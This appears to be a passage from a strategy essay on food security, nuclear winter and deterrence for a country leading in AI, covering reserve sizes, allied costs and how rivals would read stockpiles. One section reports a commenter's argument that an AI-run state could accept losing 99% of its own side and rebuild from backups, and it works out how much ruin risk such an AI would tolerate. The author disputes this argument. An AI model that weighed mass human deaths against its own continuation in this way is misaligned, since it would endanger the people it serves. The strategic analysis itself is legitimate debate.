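The sceptics are probably right about a country that has lost its power grid and most of its cities. But a leader whose defences worked would still have its industry, and the biology it would need is fairly ordinary, since bacteria that turn natural gas into protein already exist. Its problem would be building enough factories quickly. Indoor farming would still be a bad choice, because automation would have to make lamps and electricity hundreds of times cheaper for it to compete with bacteria or stored grain.

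Robots that build robots would help only if they multiplied fast or were already numerous. If their number doubles at a steady rate:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(capacity needed ÷ capacity at the start)

An AI leader can't count on an industrial transformation that begins only after it is attacked. Suppose a country starts with 1% of the capacity it needs to feed its people. If capacity doubles every year, the country takes 6.6 years to reach what it needs, and most people without stored food would die long before then. If capacity doubles every three months, it takes about 20 months, which a food reserve could cover. A country that had automated its industry before the war might start with 50% and need only one doubling.

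A country that had already gone through this transformation would also have less reason to fight, because it could wait while its economy outgrew its rival's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a future in which self-replicating factories let the United States and China outgrow Russia until Russia loses most of its influence without a war.

### Would damage matter less to a state run by AI?

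This section has so far assumed that the leader is a state that wants its people to live. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* questions this, arguing that AI makes a country much less sensitive to retaliation because its data centres can be far apart and it can restore lost AI systems from backups. In the commenter's view, an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, since the remaining 1% could rebuild unopposed.

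The post's author replied that this depends on what the state or AI values. One that cares mainly about the distant future, tolerates risk and can easily rebuild would be willing to strike with only a small military lead. A state that cares about its civilians is much easier to threaten, and would need a lead so large that it could win with almost no losses. The author thinks a democratic United States would attack China only if it were practically certain of avoiding catastrophic retaliation, and that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms.

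The last section's rule gives the highest chance of ruin a decision-maker would accept. For a planner who thought ruin 20 times as bad as victory would be good, the limit was just under 5%. A ruler who thought ruin about as bad as victory would be good would accept any risk up to 50%. An AI that lost only a tenth as much from ruin as it gained from winning would accept up to 91%, so the risk of famine would barely restrain it.

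The author's reply is stronger than the comment, at least for the near future. A backup can restore software, but not the power stations and chip factories it depends on. In late 2026, people still operate and repair these, and they need food. Until machines can maintain their own supply chain, mass starvation would also shut down the AI.

The author also sees a longer-term danger under human rulers. Once robots do the work and leaders are safe in bunkers, a government's strength no longer depends on its civilians, so it has less reason to protect them. The author doubts that leaders would therefore start a nuclear war on purpose, but sees a greater risk that they would seize resources or make dangerous threats more readily and start one by accident.

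Dictators may have more to fear from hunger than the author suggests, since food shortages can bring crowds into the streets. But a government with automated police might worry less about crowds, so it is hard to predict from a state's wealth alone how much famine would deter it.

### What would a well-fed leader still lose?

IAPS distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a country impose its will with negligible harm to itself. A country that could feed its people through a nuclear winter might still lack an overwhelming advantage.

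Feeding its allies would be the most obvious cost. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have about 760 million people, who would need roughly 860 million tonnes of grain for five years. Adding the American reserve would bring the total to over 1.2 billion tonnes, worth about $230 billion. A group of rich countries could still afford this, but it is more than three times what the United States would need alone.

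An AI leader would have selfish reasons to help. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea and are made with machines from the Netherlands and Japan. If these countries ran out of food, the leader could lose the supplies its AI lead depended on. It could try to bring the whole chip industry home before a war, but this would take years and rivals would notice.

Trade would shrink even if every ally survived. IAPS notes that a confrontation could divert resources from very rapid economic growth at home and forfeit gains from trade. A leader whose economy was doubling every few years could lose more from a long interruption than it gained by defeating its rival. Countries that could still export food would gain bargaining power. García Martínez and colleagues think Brazil, Paraguay and Guyana could feed many times their populations after a 150 Tg war if they stopped using crops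 for animal feed and fuel. If the leader's food stores ran low, it might have to accept these countries' terms.

Hungry people would also try to reach places that had food. If 50 million refugees entered the United States, a food reserve meant to last five years would last about 4.4. The country could feed them for a while, but it might instead turn them away by force, which its soldiers and voters would have to accept. García Martínez and colleagues argue that food exports from countries such as Argentina could reduce the risk of conflict and refugee crises in the surrounding region.

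Morally, the deaths abroad could matter much more than any of these. In the famine study, 16 Tg of soot leaves the United States with about as much food as before, but more than 900 million people elsewhere have none. The true number might be much lower, but a leader would have to plan a strike knowing it could kill people on this scale in countries that had no part in the conflict. The survivors would have good reason to see the leader as a threat, and to arm against it or sabotage it.

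It is unclear how much this would restrain a government. IAPS thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating other countries, but warns that hawks could win the argument if compromise looked weak. Distant famines have often had little influence on policy, but a famine the government had caused would be harder to ignore, especially for citizens with family in the affected countries.

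### Would a large reserve look like preparation for an attack?

A rival might reason that a country stores five years' food because it expects a war, perhaps one it means to start. How alarming this is depends on how often peaceful countries do the same thing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader is planning an attack, and that 90% of would-be attackers would build a reserve:

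| Share of peaceful countries that would build a reserve | Chance of a planned attack, once the rival sees one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27% |
| 50% | 3.5% |

The inputs are invented, but other inputs give the same pattern. A food reserve is alarming when hardly any other country has one, but not when many do. Food also has more innocent uses than a first-strike weapon, since the same grain would help after a huge volcanic eruption, a crop disease or a long power failure. A rival would worry less about a reserve built slowly over ten years, under a public law that named these dangers, than about secret purchases during a crisis.

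A visible reserve is also weak evidence of a planned attack, because an attacker might not need one. The United States already holds more than four years' food in December. A rival would learn more from a sudden halt to grain exports or to the use of grain as animal feed than from the size of a permanent reserve.

Even if the leader stockpiles food for innocent reasons, the reserve removes one reason for it not to attack. This matters little while the rival can still destroy the leader's cities, since that threat deters far more than a bad harvest, but it matters much more once an effective missile shield lets the leader attack with less to fear. A country that stored food before it had strong missile defences would therefore alarm its rivals less than one that added a huge reserve just as its shield was nearing completion.

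Sharing the food technology could reassure rivals more than a promise not to attack. IAPS doubts that anything a country said beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. But if a rival had working factories, tested microbes and trained staff, the leader could not easily take them back. The leader would also give up some influence by sharing, because a country that controls another's food can put pressure on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of China's control over North Korea's imports of food and coal.

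A leader that intended to strike might also want other countries to have resilient food, because fewer deaths abroad would mean less anger and fewer refugees. Sharing the technology therefore cannot prove that the leader is peaceful, and it could make a nuclear war slightly easier to contemplate. The case for sharing is still good, because the leader would not choose many of the wars and disasters that could ruin harvests. If India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war, for instance, the technology could save people in dozens of countries.

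If the factories ran only on the leader's AI, the leader could switch them off in a dispute. Other governments would trust the offer more if it included plans that local engineers could follow without that AI, along with seed and microbes kept in several countries.
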